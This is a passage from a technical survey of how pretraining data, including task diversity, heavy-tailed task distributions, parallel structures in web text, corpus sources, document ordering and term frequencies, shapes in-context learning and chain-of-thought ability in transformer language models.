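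Wurgaft and colleagues fitted α, β and γ to transformers trained on regression, on a classification task, and on guessing the mix of balls in an urn. With only these three adjustable numbers for each set of 11 training runs, the formula closely reproduced the models' predictions, including those for combinations of task count and training time left out of the fitting. In regression, it explained 97% of the variation on average. It also correctly predicted that the time to the changeover grows faster than the number of tasks. Wider networks memorized more, and their fitted β was smaller.

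Some parts of the account are less secure. The researchers fit it only to sequences from the training tasks and leave prompts from new tasks to later work. The size of compressed code is also a crude measure of how complex a predictor is for a transformer. In three of the classification settings, they had to multiply the size of the generalizing predictor's code by five to get a good fit. At a constant learning rate, some models did not fully memorize the training tasks, which the formula does not predict.

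Researchers also disagree about what happens above the threshold. Raventós and colleagues concluded that longer training only brings a model closer to ridge regression. Wurgaft and colleagues reply that in their own regression runs, with 256 and 512 tasks, the models were approaching both ridge regression and the memorizing predictor, but approaching the memorizing one faster. They expect such models to move away from ridge regression eventually. But those are far fewer tasks than the thresholds Raventós and colleagues found, and the move away from ridge regression is an extrapolation. Under Wurgaft and colleagues' own formula, it might never happen if there are so many tasks that the two predictors give nearly the same outputs.

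Both sides agree on what the models do and mostly disagree about which prior "Bayesian" refers to. The models above the threshold are not Bayesian if the prior is the distribution of the training tasks, but they roughly are if it also includes a preference for short descriptions. Under either definition, theories about the pretraining distribution need to account for the network's own bias towards simple solutions, which led it to learn a method from the 32,768 tasks in the data that also works for all the others.

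### From the number of tasks to their spread

A training set can hold many tasks that are all alike, or fewer that include some extreme ones. Azizian and Hasan (2026), in *How Does the Pretraining Distribution Shape In-Context Learning?*, ask which is better. They describe a task by its parameters θ and compare distributions whose tails differ. In a normal distribution extreme values are exceedingly rare. In a Student-t distribution they are less so, because for large θ the probability density falls only as

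π(θ) ∝ 1 / |θ|^(ν+1)

A lower ν, the number of "degrees of freedom", means a heavier tail, and an infinite ν gives the normal distribution.

#### Finding the right task

Their theorem about task selection concerns a Bayesian predictor whose prior is the whole distribution π. After T observations from a true task θ*, the average error of its posterior is at most about

constant × log(1/π(θ*)) / T

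plus a term that hardly depends on the prior. So the number of observations needed to identify a task grows with how surprising the task is under the pretraining distribution. For a single parameter and distributions with a variance of 1, the surprise comes out as follows.

| True task θ* | log(1/π), normal | log(1/π), Student-t with ν = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.9 | 3.7 |
| 10 | 50.9 | 9.7 |

The normal distribution is slightly better for the moderately unusual task, but for the extreme task it needs about five times as many observations to reach the same bound.

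#### Learning from a limited number of tasks

The other theorem is about the gap between a model's average loss on new tasks from the same distribution and its loss on the M tasks it trained on. With probability at least 1 − δ, the gap is at most of the order of

(1/√M) × δ^(−1/q) × (a factor that grows with sequence length)

where q is the highest power of θ with a finite average that the theorem uses. (When δ isn't too small for the given q and M, a milder logarithmic term replaces δ^(−1/q).) The bound falls as one over the square root of the number of tasks, so halving it takes four times as many.

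Heavier tails leave that rate unchanged but make the bound larger, because a small sample of tasks may miss a few extreme ones that contribute much of the average loss. A Student-t distribution with ν = 3 has q = 2, and for a guarantee that holds 99% of the time, the factor δ^(−1/q) is 10. With ν = 10, q is 9 and the factor is about 1.7. The bound also grows when later items in a sequence depend strongly on earlier ones, as they do in text.

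#### The Student-t experiments

To test these predictions, Azizian and Hasan trained transformers on linear regression with 64 demonstrations per sequence. They drew the training tasks from distributions with the same variance but with ν set to 3, 5, 10 or infinity. For testing, they shifted the centre of the tasks away from that of the training tasks.

With unlimited training tasks, the normal distribution gave the lowest error when the test tasks shifted only slightly, and heavy-tailed distributions did better when the test tasks shifted far. With few training tasks, the heavy-tailed distributions lost their advantage on distant tasks. Both results match the theorems. The effect on distant tasks also appeared when the models had to predict a random process that keeps returning to an average value.

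A separate experiment varied how long the past influences a sequence. Cutting the number of training tasks from 5,000 to 500 tripled the error when that influence was long-lasting, but hardly changed it when the influence was shorter.

Azizian and Hasan suggest that a long-tailed mixture of tasks in pretraining text might likewise help a model learn from prompts but hurt generalisation, and compare this with the Zipfian character frequencies in Chan and colleagues' experiments. The comparison is loose because the tail of a Zipfian distribution consists of rare items, which need not be unusual in any other way. The regression experiments instead use a tail of tasks with extreme parameters, which helps the model because the test tasks lie toward those extremes.

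### Training tasks that match the test

New tasks can differ from training tasks in ways other than distance. *Pretrain-Test Task Alignment Governs Generalization in In-Context Learning* (Letey, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues, 2025) studies training tasks that vary more in some directions than in others. If the first weight varies widely across training tasks and the second hardly varies, a model learns to infer the first from the demonstrations and to treat the second as close to zero.

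They analysed a transformer simplified enough to solve exactly, with a single attention layer and no softmax. Its error on test tasks is the sum of a general term and a misalignment term. A rough version of the misalignment term is

Σ (variance of the test tasks in a direction) / (variance of the training tasks in that direction)

Suppose the training tasks vary in two directions, with variances of 1.6 and 0.4. Test tasks with the same variances score 1.6/1.6 + 0.4/0.4 = 2. Test tasks that put all their variance of 2 into the strong direction score 2/1.6 = 1.25, and those that put it all into the weak direction score 2/0.4 = 5. The easiest test therefore uses only the strongest training direction instead of matching the training tasks. The exact formula also includes the number of tasks, the context length and the noise, because a model can't learn the training variances perfectly from limited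 data.

More training tasks reduced the error when the test tasks were well aligned with them. When the alignment was poor, more tasks could increase the error, presumably because the model learned more precisely which directions it could neglect.

The best training tasks for a given test also do not always match the test exactly. When tasks were few, Letey and colleagues got lower errors by concentrating the training tasks on fewer directions than the test would use. A model then learns the main directions well instead of learning all of them badly. Too much concentration raised the error again, and the benefit shrank as the number of training tasks grew. As in the Student-t experiments, a wide spread of tasks helps only when there are enough tasks to cover it.

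The alignment measure also had a rank correlation of 0.99 with the error of an ordinary two-layer transformer. Two simpler measures reached 0.98 and 0.96, so the experiment is much stronger evidence that alignment matters than that the exact formula is right.

In *A Unified Framework for In-Context Learning with Causal and Masked Language Models*, Liu, Xie and colleagues (2026) prove a more general bound on the error, with an extra term controlled by the distance between the training and test distributions. The bound covers models that fill in blanks as well as models that predict the next token. Because it is only an upper bound, it doesn't conflict with the finding that a mismatch between the two distributions can help.

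### Unlimited variety that doesn't help

If variety were all that mattered, the ideal training set would contain every possible task. Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues (2026) tried something close to this in *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data*. They generated random programs in a minimal language that can express any computation, and trained transformers to predict the programs' output. They made a second training set from randomly generated grammars, which produce sequences with nested structure somewhat like that of sentences.

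Their own method, self-play, replaces these fixed sources with one that adapts. A generator network writes programs, a learner network trains on their output, and the generator gets a reward for programs that push the learner further in the direction it has recently been improving. Neither network trains on natural data.

The researchers then tested the learners with demonstrations of six tasks:

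- reversing a string
- simulating a stack, a list that adds and removes items at one end
- looking up the partner of an item
- finding the maximum of some numbers
- finding the minimum
- adding numbers up

Self-play models improved with more demonstrations on all six tasks and came close to 100% on the first three. Models trained on grammars were good at looking up partners but weak at the other tasks. Models trained on random programs showed little sign of learning from demonstrations.

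The failure of random programs is the most relevant result here, because that source could in principle produce every task in the test. In practice, it produced an enormous number of different programs but too few tasks worth learning. Among 164 million random programs, the researchers found some that counted up in equal steps but none that produced Fibonacci numbers or powers. The generator had produced programs for both by round 512 of self-play.

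This doesn't isolate the effect of variety, because self-play also changes the order of the training data and adjusts its difficulty as the learner improves. All the models had fewer than 25 million weights, so larger ones might not do as badly on the fixed sources. On ordinary text and code, the models trained on grammars predicted better than the self-play models, so a narrower source can be better if it resembles the test data.

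### What counts as a task in text

In regression, a task is one list of weights, and all 32,768 tasks at the threshold belong to a single family, the linear functions. Text isn't labeled by task, and Raventós and colleagues say it is unclear how to divide a corpus into tasks or measure their diversity. But they think their moderate threshold may help explain why language models can solve tasks quite unlike their training text.

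The tasks in web text can be counted as families, such as translating, summarising and naming capitals, or as particular mappings within a family. In the second case, every questionnaire with its own answer codes, every table with its own columns and every glossary is a separate task. The first count might run to hundreds or thousands, and the second to many millions. Regression corresponds to the second count, by which web text almost certainly contains more than 32,768 tasks. But that comparison means little, because the threshold changed with the size of the model and the number of weights, and nobody knows how many "weights" a language task has.

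Panwar and colleagues also tested models on new families of functions, which are harder than new mappings. They built the functions from products of two input numbers, such as x₁x₃ or x₂². Ten input numbers give 55 such products, and each family used a set of ten, so there are about 29 billion possible families. They trained models on between 10 and 5,000 families. Models trained on few families did badly on functions from unseen ones. Models trained on more did about as well on unseen families as on familiar ones, but somewhat worse on familiar ones than models trained on fewer. A tiny fraction of the possible families was enough, probably because they all draw on the same 55 products.

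A count of the tasks in text would have to account for such overlap, since two tasks that share most of their parts add less variety than two that share none. It would also have to account for frequency. The regression tasks were all equally common, but a corpus may contain a million glossaries and only a handful of pages with stray characters between the letters of each word. Counting those pages as one more task would be a poor measure of how much a model could have learned from them.

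## Removing and rearranging real pretraining text

The sequences in the regression experiments are already laid out like prompts, but most web text isn't. To find out which features of ordinary text teach a model to use prompts, some researchers have altered real training text and measured the effect. GPT-2's developers had not tested whether prompting would stop working if they removed WebText's naturally occurring demonstrations. Chen, Zhao and colleagues came close to running that test in *Parallel Structures in Pre-training Data Yield In-Context Learning* (2024).

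### Phrases that share a template

Few web pages contain lists of worked examples, but many contain phrases that resemble one another. An article on child health might mention "mortality rates again in 2015" and soon afterwards "Infant mortality in 2013". A model can use the first phrase to predict that a year will follow "Infant mortality in", much as it would use a demonstration.

Chen and colleagues call such a pair a parallel structure, which they define as two phrases in the same context window that come from the same distribution. Each phrase consists of a context c and the token x that follows it. Here the tokens are "2015" and "2013".

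Two phrases are too little data for an ordinary statistical test of whether they come from the same distribution, so Chen and colleagues used a language model as the detector. If two phrases are examples of the same task, training on the first should make the second easier to predict. The test has three steps:

1. Record the probability that GPT-2's smallest version gives to the last token of the later phrase.
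2. Take one step of gradient descent on the earlier phrase.
3. Measure the probability again with the new weights.

The strength of the parallel structure is the change in log probability,

α = log p(x_later | c_later; new weights) − log p(x_later | c_later; old weights)

If the step raised the probability of "2013" from 2% to 3%, for example, α would be log 1.5, or about 0.41.

A window of 1,024 tokens has about a thousand possible earlier phrases, and taking a separate gradient step for each would require too much compute. Chen and colleagues therefore took one step on 128 phrases at a time. With this shortcut, they could tell that something in a stretch of text helps predict the later phrase, but not which earlier phrase does. On 10,000 windows, the shortcut's scores had a correlation of 0.71 with those from the full method.

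Besides repeated words, the method found some pairs of phrases that shared a format, such as a line break followed by a year, and others that shared grammar, such as a pronoun followed by a verb. A few depended on knowledge, such as a basketball player's name followed by the player's position. The two phrases in a pair were 343 tokens apart on average, so a model has to use text from well before the current sentence to benefit from them.

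### What happened without them

To remove the strongest parallel structures, Chen and colleagues replaced the last token of each later phrase with a random token from the vocabulary. They then continued training four GPT-2 models, with 117 million to 1.6 billion weights, on the damaged text. For comparison, they trained the same models on clean text and on text with the same number of tokens replaced at random positions.

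The test had nine tasks, such as putting verbs into the past tense and recognising palindromes, with 64 to 128 demonstrations in each prompt. The table below gives scores for two of the models, in percentage points above guessing, averaged over the tasks. The last column covers all four models.

| Text used for further training | 345 million weights | 744 million weights | Average relative drop, four models |
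|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 34.8 | 38.6 | – |
| Random tokens replaced | 34.9 | 42.6 | 1.5% |
| Parallel structures replaced | 16.7 | 24.3 | 51.1% |
| Parallel structures replaced, except repeated word pairs | 20.8 | 28.6 | 37.9% |
| Other long-range dependencies replaced | 28.1 | 37.6 | 17.5% |

Random damage had such a small average effect partly because it raised the scores of the two largest models. Damaging parallel structures lowered every model's score, but by less in the larger models. The drop was 52% in the model with 345 million weights, and 37% and 38% in the two largest. The experiment is therefore a poor guide to how much a model hundreds of times larger would lose.

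The last row of the table reports a test of a simpler explanation, that parallel structures help a model only because they teach it to use distant context. For this test, Chen and colleagues damaged tokens that were outside any parallel structure but were much easier to predict with the whole window than with a few preceding words. The two largest models lost less than 3% of their scores.

A low score on a prompt can also mean that a model has forgotten how to do the task. To test for this, Chen and colleagues fine-tuned the models on 128 examples of each task. The largest model reached 62.4% after training without parallel structures and 62.1% after training with random damage. For each of the other three models, the two scores were within half a point of each other. The models could still do the tasks, but had become worse at working out from a prompt which task to do.

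Puzzlingly, the models' scores for copying their input still fell by 81.8% when repeated word pairs were left intact. By contrast, HAPAX, which removed the training reward for repeated pairs, weakened copying but left overall few-shot accuracy almost unchanged. Chen and colleagues take the 81.8% drop as a sign that models generalise from one kind of parallel structure to another. But their exception covered only phrases ending in the same two tokens, so a name that recurred after a different word could still have been damaged, which could have hurt copying directly.

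#### Removing a lesson or teaching the opposite

Besides removing useful examples, the random tokens may have trained the model to rely less on patterns, because the phrases in the damaged text that best fitted an earlier pattern were the ones that ended in nonsense.

GPT-2 could already use demonstrations, and leaving the tokens out of the loss would probably have preserved that ability. Chen and colleagues used noise partly so that the models could unlearn it. They continued from trained models because training from random weights was too expensive. Their experiment shows that models can lose the ability to use prompts when patterns in their training text become unreliable. It doesn't show that a new model would fail to develop this ability from text without parallel structures.

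The tasks were also simple, since GPT-2 models fail at most complex ones. Even so, this is some of the most direct evidence on the distribution mismatch, because the training text was ordinary web pages and the tests were few-shot prompts.

### Passages that help

Han, Simig and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding In-Context Learning via Supportive Pretraining Data*, searched for text that strengthens in-context learning instead of damaging text that might strengthen it. They used OPT-6.7B, a language model with 6.7 billion weights, and 2.5 million passages of 2,048 tokens each, about 3% of the model's pretraining data.

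For each of six classification tasks, the researchers calculated the gradient that would make the model better at answering prompts with demonstrations, and the gradient from each passage under ordinary next-token prediction. They first selected the 400 passages whose gradients were closest in direction to the task gradient. After training the model briefly on these, they recalculated the task gradient and selected another 400, for up to five rounds.

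After just one pass through at most 2,000 selected passages, the model reached 64.7% accuracy on spam detection, compared with 46.6% after training on the same number of random passages. On film reviews it reached 83.2%, compared with 75.9%. The selected passages did clearly better than random ones on four of the six tasks. They gave little or no benefit when the prompt had no demonstrations, so they seem to have improved the model's use of demonstrations rather than its knowledge of the task. Han and colleagues reported the best of the five rounds for each task, which probably makes the gains look somewhat larger than they are.

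They then found that the selected passages were no closer to the tasks in subject matter than random passages were, so a model apparently doesn't need to train on film reviews to get better at using prompts about film reviews. This doesn't count against the theory of Xie and colleagues, because a latent concept can be a format as well as a subject.

The selected passages did contain more rare tokens, as one would expect from the Omniglot experiments. They also differed in how much distant text helped to predict the next token, which Han and colleagues measured as

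gain = loss with a short context − loss with a long context

The short context averaged 128 tokens, and the long one had up to 1,024. Passages that support in-context learning had a smaller gain than average, though one might expect a large one. Han and colleagues suggest that these passages contain distracting material, so the model has to learn which earlier parts are relevant, as it does in a prompt with demonstrations from several classes. Another possibility is that OPT had already learned what it could from easier passages. The search used the finished model, so passages that helped early in pretraining might no longer have stood out.

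Han and colleagues describe these comparisons as correlational. A stronger test would be to choose passages only for their rare words and see whether training on them has the same effect.

### Blogs, news and encyclopedias

Whole sources of text can differ as much as individual passages. For *On the Effect of Pretraining Corpora on In-context Learning*, Shin, Lee and colleagues (2022) trained Korean language models with 1.3 billion weights on different parts of the data for HyperCLOVA, a Korean counterpart of GPT-3. Most of the models trained on about 150 billion tokens, repeating the smaller sources as needed. The prompts contained 70 demonstrations for the sentiment and news-topic tasks and 4 for reading comprehension.

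| Training text | Distinct tokens (billions) | Sentiment, % correct | Reading comprehension, % exact | News topics, F1 (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All sources | 150 | 84.6 | 56.2 | 59.6 |
| Blogs | 150 | 83.5 | 50.7 | 60.7 |
| Community sites | 82.5 | 57.8 | 3.1 | 11.0 |
| News | 73.1 | 50.7 | 0.1 | 14.4 |
| Questions and answers | 27.0 | 54.7 | 4.9 | 9.2 |
| Encyclopedias | 1.7 | 53.8 | 0.7 | 28.0 |
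| Questions and answers + encyclopedias | 28.7 | 59.2 | 42.1 | 42.8 |
| Community sites + questions and answers | 109.5 | 76.4 | 38.5 | 57.0 |
| Community sites + news | 150 | 54.2 | 9.0 | 8.2 |

Training on blogs alone worked nearly as well as training on all sources together, while training on community sites and news hardly worked. The amount of text doesn't explain this. When Shin and colleagues cut the blog and community data to 27 billion tokens each, the blog model scored 80.3% on sentiment and the community model 49.9%, no better than guessing. A model trained on only 6 billion tokens sampled from all sources scored 74.7%, well above the one trained on 150 billion tokens of community sites and news.

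More surprisingly, neither the question-and-answer site nor the encyclopedias alone produced a model that could do reading comprehension from a prompt, but together they produced one that answered 42.1% of questions exactly. The last row shows that combining two weak sources doesn't always work.

The news model shows how an unfamiliar kind of prompt can hurt performance. Without demonstrations, it scored 48.0 on sorting news headlines by topic, better than the model trained on everything (42.8), so it evidently had some relevant knowledge. With 70 demonstrations, its score fell to 14.4. The distribution mismatch might be expected to cause this kind of failure, but it is unclear why the blog model avoided it.

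Low perplexity on ordinary text did not guarantee success either. Among the models trained on one source, the community model had the second-lowest perplexity on held-out text from all seven sources. When Shin and colleagues fine-tuned some of the models on the tasks, the differences between them became much smaller.

Shin and colleagues suggest that mixed text works because it contains more varied next-word prediction tasks, like the varied functions in the regression experiments. They didn't count tasks or measure repetition in each source, so this remains a guess. Blogs differ from news in many ways, and parallel structures, informal lists and changes of topic could all contribute.

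### Which documents share a window

Developers usually fill each training window by joining unrelated documents. A page about tax law may follow a recipe, and the recipe doesn't help the model predict the page. *In-context Pretraining* (Shi, Min and colleagues, 2023) changed only the order of the documents, placing related ones together.

"In-Context Pretraining" converts each of 235 million web documents into a vector and finds its ten nearest neighbours. It then builds a path through the whole collection, moving from each document to the most similar neighbour not yet visited, or to a new starting point when none are left. Cutting the path into pieces of 8,192 tokens gives training windows of mostly related text, with every document used only once.

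The models had 0.3 to 7 billion weights. On seven classification datasets with 32 demonstrations, average accuracy rose from 66.0% when pretraining documents were in random order to 71.3% when related documents were placed together. Reading comprehension scores rose from 37.6% to 43.2%. On two sets of trivia questions without supporting text, the reordered model matched the ordinary one on the first (17.0%) and scored slightly lower on the second (48.0% against 49.3%). Shi and colleagues think the reordered model memorized less. This resembles the trade-off in the Omniglot experiments, where a useful context reduced the need for memorization.

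Related documents can be too similar. With near-duplicates left in, perplexity on Wikipedia was 8.3, slightly worse than with random order (8.2). Removing them lowered it to 7.3. A model can predict a near-duplicate by copying the earlier version, which teaches it little besides copying.

#### Less distraction

The gain could come from learning to connect related documents, or merely from avoiding distraction by unrelated ones. Zhao, Qu and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing The Impact of Sequence Composition on Language Model Pre-Training*, compared the two explanations using models with 1.3 billion weights trained on the same 150 billion tokens. In one version, the model could use only the current document to predict each token. The results below are for windows of 2,048 tokens.

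| Contents of a training window | Few-shot accuracy, % | Trivia without supporting text, % | Zipf coefficient within a window |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random documents | 63.5 | 10.3 | 2.122 |
| Random documents from one source | 65.0 | 11.1 | 2.119 |
| Related documents | 70.9 | 11.3 | 2.107 |
| Documents hidden from each other | 70.5 | 11.6 | 2.119 |

Hiding the other documents helped about as much as choosing related ones, and with windows of 8,192 tokens it helped more (71.2% compared with 69.5%). Even 256 tokens into a new document, models trained without hiding still gave about half their attention to an unrelated document before it, so ordinary training apparently leaves models easily distracted by unrelated text.

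Training on related documents did have an advantage on HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several passages. With the shorter windows, models trained this way scored 10.3%, compared with 8.3% for models trained with documents hidden from one another. Learning across documents may therefore help on tasks that require combining information, but most of the gain on few-shot classification could come from less distraction.

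A model that never uses one document to predict another can still learn from demonstrations, so the ability to use prompts must be learnable from single documents. Models trained without the abrupt jumps between joined documents also did better than models trained with them, which weighs against the idea that those jumps prepare models for the jumps in a prompt.

#### A different Zipf coefficient

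For the last column of the table, Zhao and colleagues followed Han and colleagues in fitting a power law to each window's token counts separately. The resulting coefficient is easy to confuse with the corpus-wide Zipf exponent, which comes from the same power law but describes how common each word or class is over the entire training set.

At a coefficient of 2, the tenth most common token in the window appears a hundredth as often as the most common one. At a lower coefficient, less common tokens make up a larger share of the window.

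Han and colleagues read a low coefficient as less burstiness and more rare tokens, while Zhao and colleagues read it as more burstiness. The coefficient doesn't measure burstiness directly, because it ignores which tokens are common. A window with twenty uses of "catamaran" and one with twenty uses of "and" can have identical coefficients, although only the first contains a burst. Detecting a burst requires comparing a word's frequency in the window with its frequency elsewhere.

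The coefficient also does not explain the accuracies. Training on random documents from one source and training with documents hidden from each other both have a coefficient of 2.119, but their few-shot accuracies differ by more than 5 points. Zhao and colleagues conclude that less distraction may explain the cases where a lower coefficient did go with better results.

### How much is memory?

All these experiments measure accuracy on prompts, but a model could also score well by remembering the answers. Razeghi, Logan and colleagues (2022), in *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning*, looked for signs of this in arithmetic. They studied GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, because its training data, the Pile, is public and they could count how often each number appeared in it.

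A typical prompt asked "What is 24 times 18?" after a few solved examples. If the model had learned to multiply, they reasoned, it should do about as well with 23 as with 24. In fact its accuracy with 24 was more than 20 points higher, and 24 is also the more common number in the Pile. To summarise such differences, they subtracted the accuracy on the rarest tenth of numbers from the accuracy on the most common tenth:

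gap = accuracy (most common 10%) − accuracy (rarest 10%)

With two demonstrations, GPT-J answered 35.9% of multiplication questions correctly, and the gap was 77.6 points. It answered 88.2% of addition questions correctly, with a gap of 16.8 points. Even the "rare" numbers appeared millions of times in the training data.

Longer prompts did not close the accuracy gap between common and rare numbers. In one test, Razeghi and colleagues replaced the word "plus" with "#", so the model had to infer the operation from the demonstrations. Going from 2 to 16 demonstrations raised accuracy from 7.8% to 26.2% but widened the gap from 18.1 to 38.5 points, because the extra demonstrations helped mostly with common numbers.

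This gap in accuracy between common and rare numbers is a serious objection to treating few-shot arithmetic as evidence of general reasoning. GPT-3's developers had searched the training data for whole test problems and found very few, but that search would have missed an effect of single numbers. The gap is weaker evidence that the models recalled the answers, because common numbers such as 10 and 20 are also easy to multiply, and a model may have better representations of tokens it has seen more often. Razeghi and colleagues make no causal claim and note that common and rare numbers may differ in other ways. The gap also disappeared on one task, converting decades to years, which only requires appending a zero. GPT-J got 99.6% of those conversions right when given eight demonstrations.

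The objection is also incomplete, because memory alone doesn't explain why two demonstrations raised GPT-J's accuracy on multiplication from 5.4% to 35.9%. The model's weights held the same information about the numbers with or without the demonstrations. It was therefore important for Chen and colleagues to measure fine-tuning accuracy separately.

#### Changing the frequencies

In *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison in Language Models*, Chan, Huang and colleagues (2026) provide the missing causal test, using questions such as whether France or Brazil is larger. They trained models with 163 million weights from scratch on web text mixed with a small share of correct comparison sentences. At each stage, they used regression to test whether a model's choices followed how often each country had appeared in training, its position in the question or its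 actual size.

With 0.1% comparison sentences, the models first chose the country they had seen more often, then tended to choose whichever came in a particular position, and finally began to choose the right one. They never began to choose the right one with 0.01% or less, and with 1% they skipped the stage of choosing by position.

Chan and colleagues then selected web text in which all countries appeared about equally often. This made the models' early preference for common countries much weaker, and balancing the comparison sentences too nearly removed it. The models also learned the right answers sooner. So at this scale, a skewed distribution causes a frequency bias. The bias faded during training, but even near the end the models were more accurate when the right answer was the more common country.

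In the Omniglot experiments, a skewed distribution helped a network both memorize in its weights and use the context. Here it hurt performance, probably because the questions depend on facts about every country, including the rare ones. The prompt contains no demonstrations to supply facts missing from the weights.

The same order of phases appeared in OLMo-2, a family of open models trained on ordinary text. The versions with 1 and 7 billion weights never learned to compare areas, while the 13-billion version did after about a trillion tokens and the 32-billion version after about 400 billion. Nobody changed the data for these models, so the causal evidence comes only from the small models whose data was changed. Chan and colleagues acknowledge another weakness in that evidence, which is that balancing the countries also changes the subjects of the text. For example, reducing the text about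 the United States also reduces the text about American politics.

### Adding documents that require the prompt

A model that can rely on copying or familiar words may need training text where those shortcuts fail. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *From Copying to Composition*, designed a task in which copying and applying a rule give different answers. A prompt defines endings for made-up words, for example "-or" for big, "-il" for small, "-um" for one and "-nak" for many. It then shows three of the four combinations, including "big one zud = zud-or-um", and asks for "big many wug". Applying the definitions gives "wug-or-nak", while copying the ending from the nearest example gives "wug-or-um".

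Of 17 models, six strongly preferred the copied answer and eight strongly preferred the correct one. Size did not determine which, since Pythia with 12 billion parameters copied while Qwen3 with 1.7 billion applied the definitions.

Yang and colleagues also followed the 7-billion-weight OLMo-2 through pretraining. At each checkpoint they blocked the model's attention either to the misleading ending in the nearest example or to the word "many" in the question, and measured which change had more effect on its preference. The ending mattered more at first, but "many" overtook it between 336 and 630 billion tokens. Accuracy would not have shown this change, because the model began to choose the right answer more often than chance only at about 1.5 trillion tokens. It began to write the right answer without a list of options at about 3.6 trillion.

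They then tried to produce the change by adding text. They continued training SmolLM2, a model with 1.7 billion weights. Of the combined probability it gave the copied and right answers, 82% initially went to the copied one. They made 3% of the training stream synthetic documents that define endings and then ask for combinations of them. The made-up words in these documents were different from those in the test. After 50 million tokens, the probability of copying was close to zero and the model wrote the right answer 56% of the time. By the end of training it was nearly always right, and its loss on ordinary text had changed almost not at all.

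Real passages that define a term and use it later had no such effect, even after a billion tokens of further training. Suppressing the attention heads that favoured copying did not help a smaller version of the model produce the right answer either. Yang and colleagues concluded that a model must be trained repeatedly to answer from definitions in the context. In the smaller model, this training worked just as well without missing combinations, using documents in which every requested combination had already appeared with another word.

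Training on the synthetic documents produced no reliable gain on other tests of combining instructions. For a second kind of training text, Yang and colleagues had a language model rewrite real passages as exercises that define a label or rule and ask a question that depends on it. Fine-tuning on these exercises raised accuracy on classification with made-up labels by 17.6, 17.2 and 3.7 points on three datasets, but left performance on the word endings unchanged.

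This narrow transfer is hard to reconcile with Chen and colleagues' suggestion that models generalise from one kind of parallel structure to another. A model may need to train on many kinds of parallel structure before it can follow an unfamiliar one. The synthetic documents all used one format, while the parallel structures in web text range from dates to basketball positions.

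## Compositional and locally connected data: new tasks and chain-of-thought prompts

Some tasks appear in no document but combine tasks that appear in many. Few web pages list people next to the capitals of their home countries, for example, but many give people's nationalities or countries' capitals. The theory of Xie and colleagues covers the combined task only if pretraining included it as a separate concept, and their networks failed on unseen concepts. Two theories from 2023 try to explain how a model could combine the parts, and why it helps to use a chain-of-thought prompt, which makes the model write out the intermediate steps.

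### Documents built from reusable operations

Hahn and Goyal (2023), in *A Theory of Emergent In-Context Learning as Implicit Structure Induction*, describe text with a grammar that generates whole documents in two steps:

1. Pick rules at random to build a tree of operations, such as "name the capital of x".
2. Apply the operations to particular objects and write out the result.

The same operation can appear in the trees for a travel guide, a quiz and a news story. Objects can pass from one part of a tree to another, so the "capital" operation can take as input a country that was found by selecting a person and looking up that person's country. A tree can also contain a loop, which applies one operation to several objects in turn, as in a list of countries and their capitals.

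A few-shot prompt would be unusual as a biography, but it has a short description in this grammar, as a loop over one operation. Hahn and Goyal measure description length D by the number of nodes in its derivation tree. A tree with D nodes has a probability of at least e^(−ρD) for some constant ρ, so a task with a short description can't be extremely rare.

Their main theorem is about an ideal predictor of such text. Suppose it completes n prompts for a task φ, with no demonstrations in the first prompt and one more in each prompt after that. Then

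expected number of wrong answers ≤ constant × (R_n + D(φ))

The iteration complexity R_n measures how much longer the description gets when an operation applies to n objects instead of one. If R_n grows more slowly than n, the error rate falls towards zero as the number of demonstrations increases. A grammar with loops can keep R_n small. If a grammar has no way to repeat an operation on different objects, R_n is infinite, so the theorem provides no guarantee.

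The bound holds because seeing the right answer after a mistake provides at least one bit of information about the task. If the predictor's most probable answer is wrong, the right answer had a probability of at most one half. A task with a short description takes few bits to specify, so the predictor can make only a few mistakes.

#### A combination that no document used

Suppose a prompt contains "Albert Einstein: Berlin" and "Mahatma Gandhi: New Delhi", followed by "Pablo Picasso:". The task is to find the person's country and then its capital. For illustration, suppose the grammar chooses a loop, the operation "country of" and the operation "capital of", each with probability 1 in 10. A document that combines all three then has a probability of 1 in 1,000, even if the training data contains no such document.

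The rival explanation is that the text is a random list in which any of 200 capitals is equally likely to follow each name. Its prior probability is close to 1.

| Demonstrations | Weight of the random list | Weight of the combination | Posterior of the combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1/1,000 | 0.1% |
| 1 | 1/200 | 1/1,000 | 17% |
| 2 | 1/40,000 | 1/1,000 | 98% |

After two demonstrations, the predictor gives "Madrid" a probability of about 98%. "Place of birth" would be a shorter description, but the demonstrations rule it out because Einstein was born in Ulm and Gandhi in Porbandar. The predictor can make at most nine mistakes on this task, however long the prompt gets, because log₂ 1,000 is just under 10.

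This is still Bayesian inference, as in the theory of Xie and colleagues, but the candidates are all the trees the grammar can build instead of a fixed list of concepts. The theorem assumes a predictor that already knows the grammar, whereas a network trained on a limited sample might learn the documents without learning the parts they have in common.

### Training on the output of small programs

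To see what real networks learn, Hahn and Goyal made up a world of 30 objects and ten functions, each of which maps every object to an object. Short random programs, some with if-then-else conditions, generated the training documents by looping over objects, looking up related ones and printing their names. They trained transformers with 14 to 85 million weights on 500 million tokens of this text, and trained others on the same amount of text from three simpler sources. The table describes the largest models, with 14 demonstrations per prompt.

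| Training documents | Performance on the test prompts |
|---|---|
| Five hidden Markov models, as in GINC | Failed |
| Lists of one function's inputs and outputs, laid out like prompts | Could only apply a single function |
| A new hidden Markov model for each document | Above chance on some types of task |
| Random programs | Above chance on every type, nearly perfect on the simplest |

Training on text laid out like prompts was less useful than training on varied documents. The researchers also removed every document containing text that would have been a valid prompt for one of the test tasks, less than 0.02% of the total. The accuracies of a model trained on the rest correlated closely with the original model's. The models didn't need to see prompts for the test tasks during training, though the programs' documents still contained a great deal of repetition.

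Other results agree with the theorem. Tasks with longer logical definitions needed more demonstrations. Adding functions to the world made the tasks harder, while adding objects did not. Removing either loops or the ability to look up related objects from the programs eliminated in-context learning, but removing conditions made no noticeable difference.

#### Steps before the answer

Hahn and Goyal also chose two functions that never occurred in the same program. The theorem doesn't cover this case, because the programs could not have produced a document that combined the two functions. Keeping them apart did little harm on tasks that relate visible objects, but no model could apply one function to the result of the other in a single step.

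Writing the intermediate object before the answer, as in "Pablo Picasso: Spain, Madrid", solved the problem even for the smallest model. Writing it after the answer helped less, and only with the larger models. Intermediate steps also let the models combine three or four functions.

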